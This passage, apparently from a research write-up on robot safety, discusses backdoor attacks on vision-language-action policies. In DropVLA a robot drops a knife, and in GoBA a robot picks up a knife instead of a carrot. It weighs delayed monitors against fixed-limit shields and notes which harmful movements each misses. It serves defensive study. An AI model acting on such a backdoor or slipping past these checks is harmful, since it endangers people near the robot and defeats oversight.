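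Sometimes one harmful action is too many. DropVLA makes a robot open its gripper, and *TMT* gives the example of a robot suddenly dropping a knife. A monitor with an average delay of 5.7 queries offers little protection in such cases. The delay is avoidable, because a monitor can calculate its score before the robot moves. A developer could block the first suspicious action and accept more false alarms, which is reasonable if an unnecessary pause lasts a few seconds.

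Alternatively, a separate controller, called a shield, can enforce fixed limits on any policy's actions, such as a maximum speed near people. A shield can block even the first harmful action because it doesn't have to detect a trigger, but it covers only the dangers that someone specified. Under the GoBA attack, for example, a real robot arm picked up a knife instead of a carrot, using movements that a speed limit would allow.
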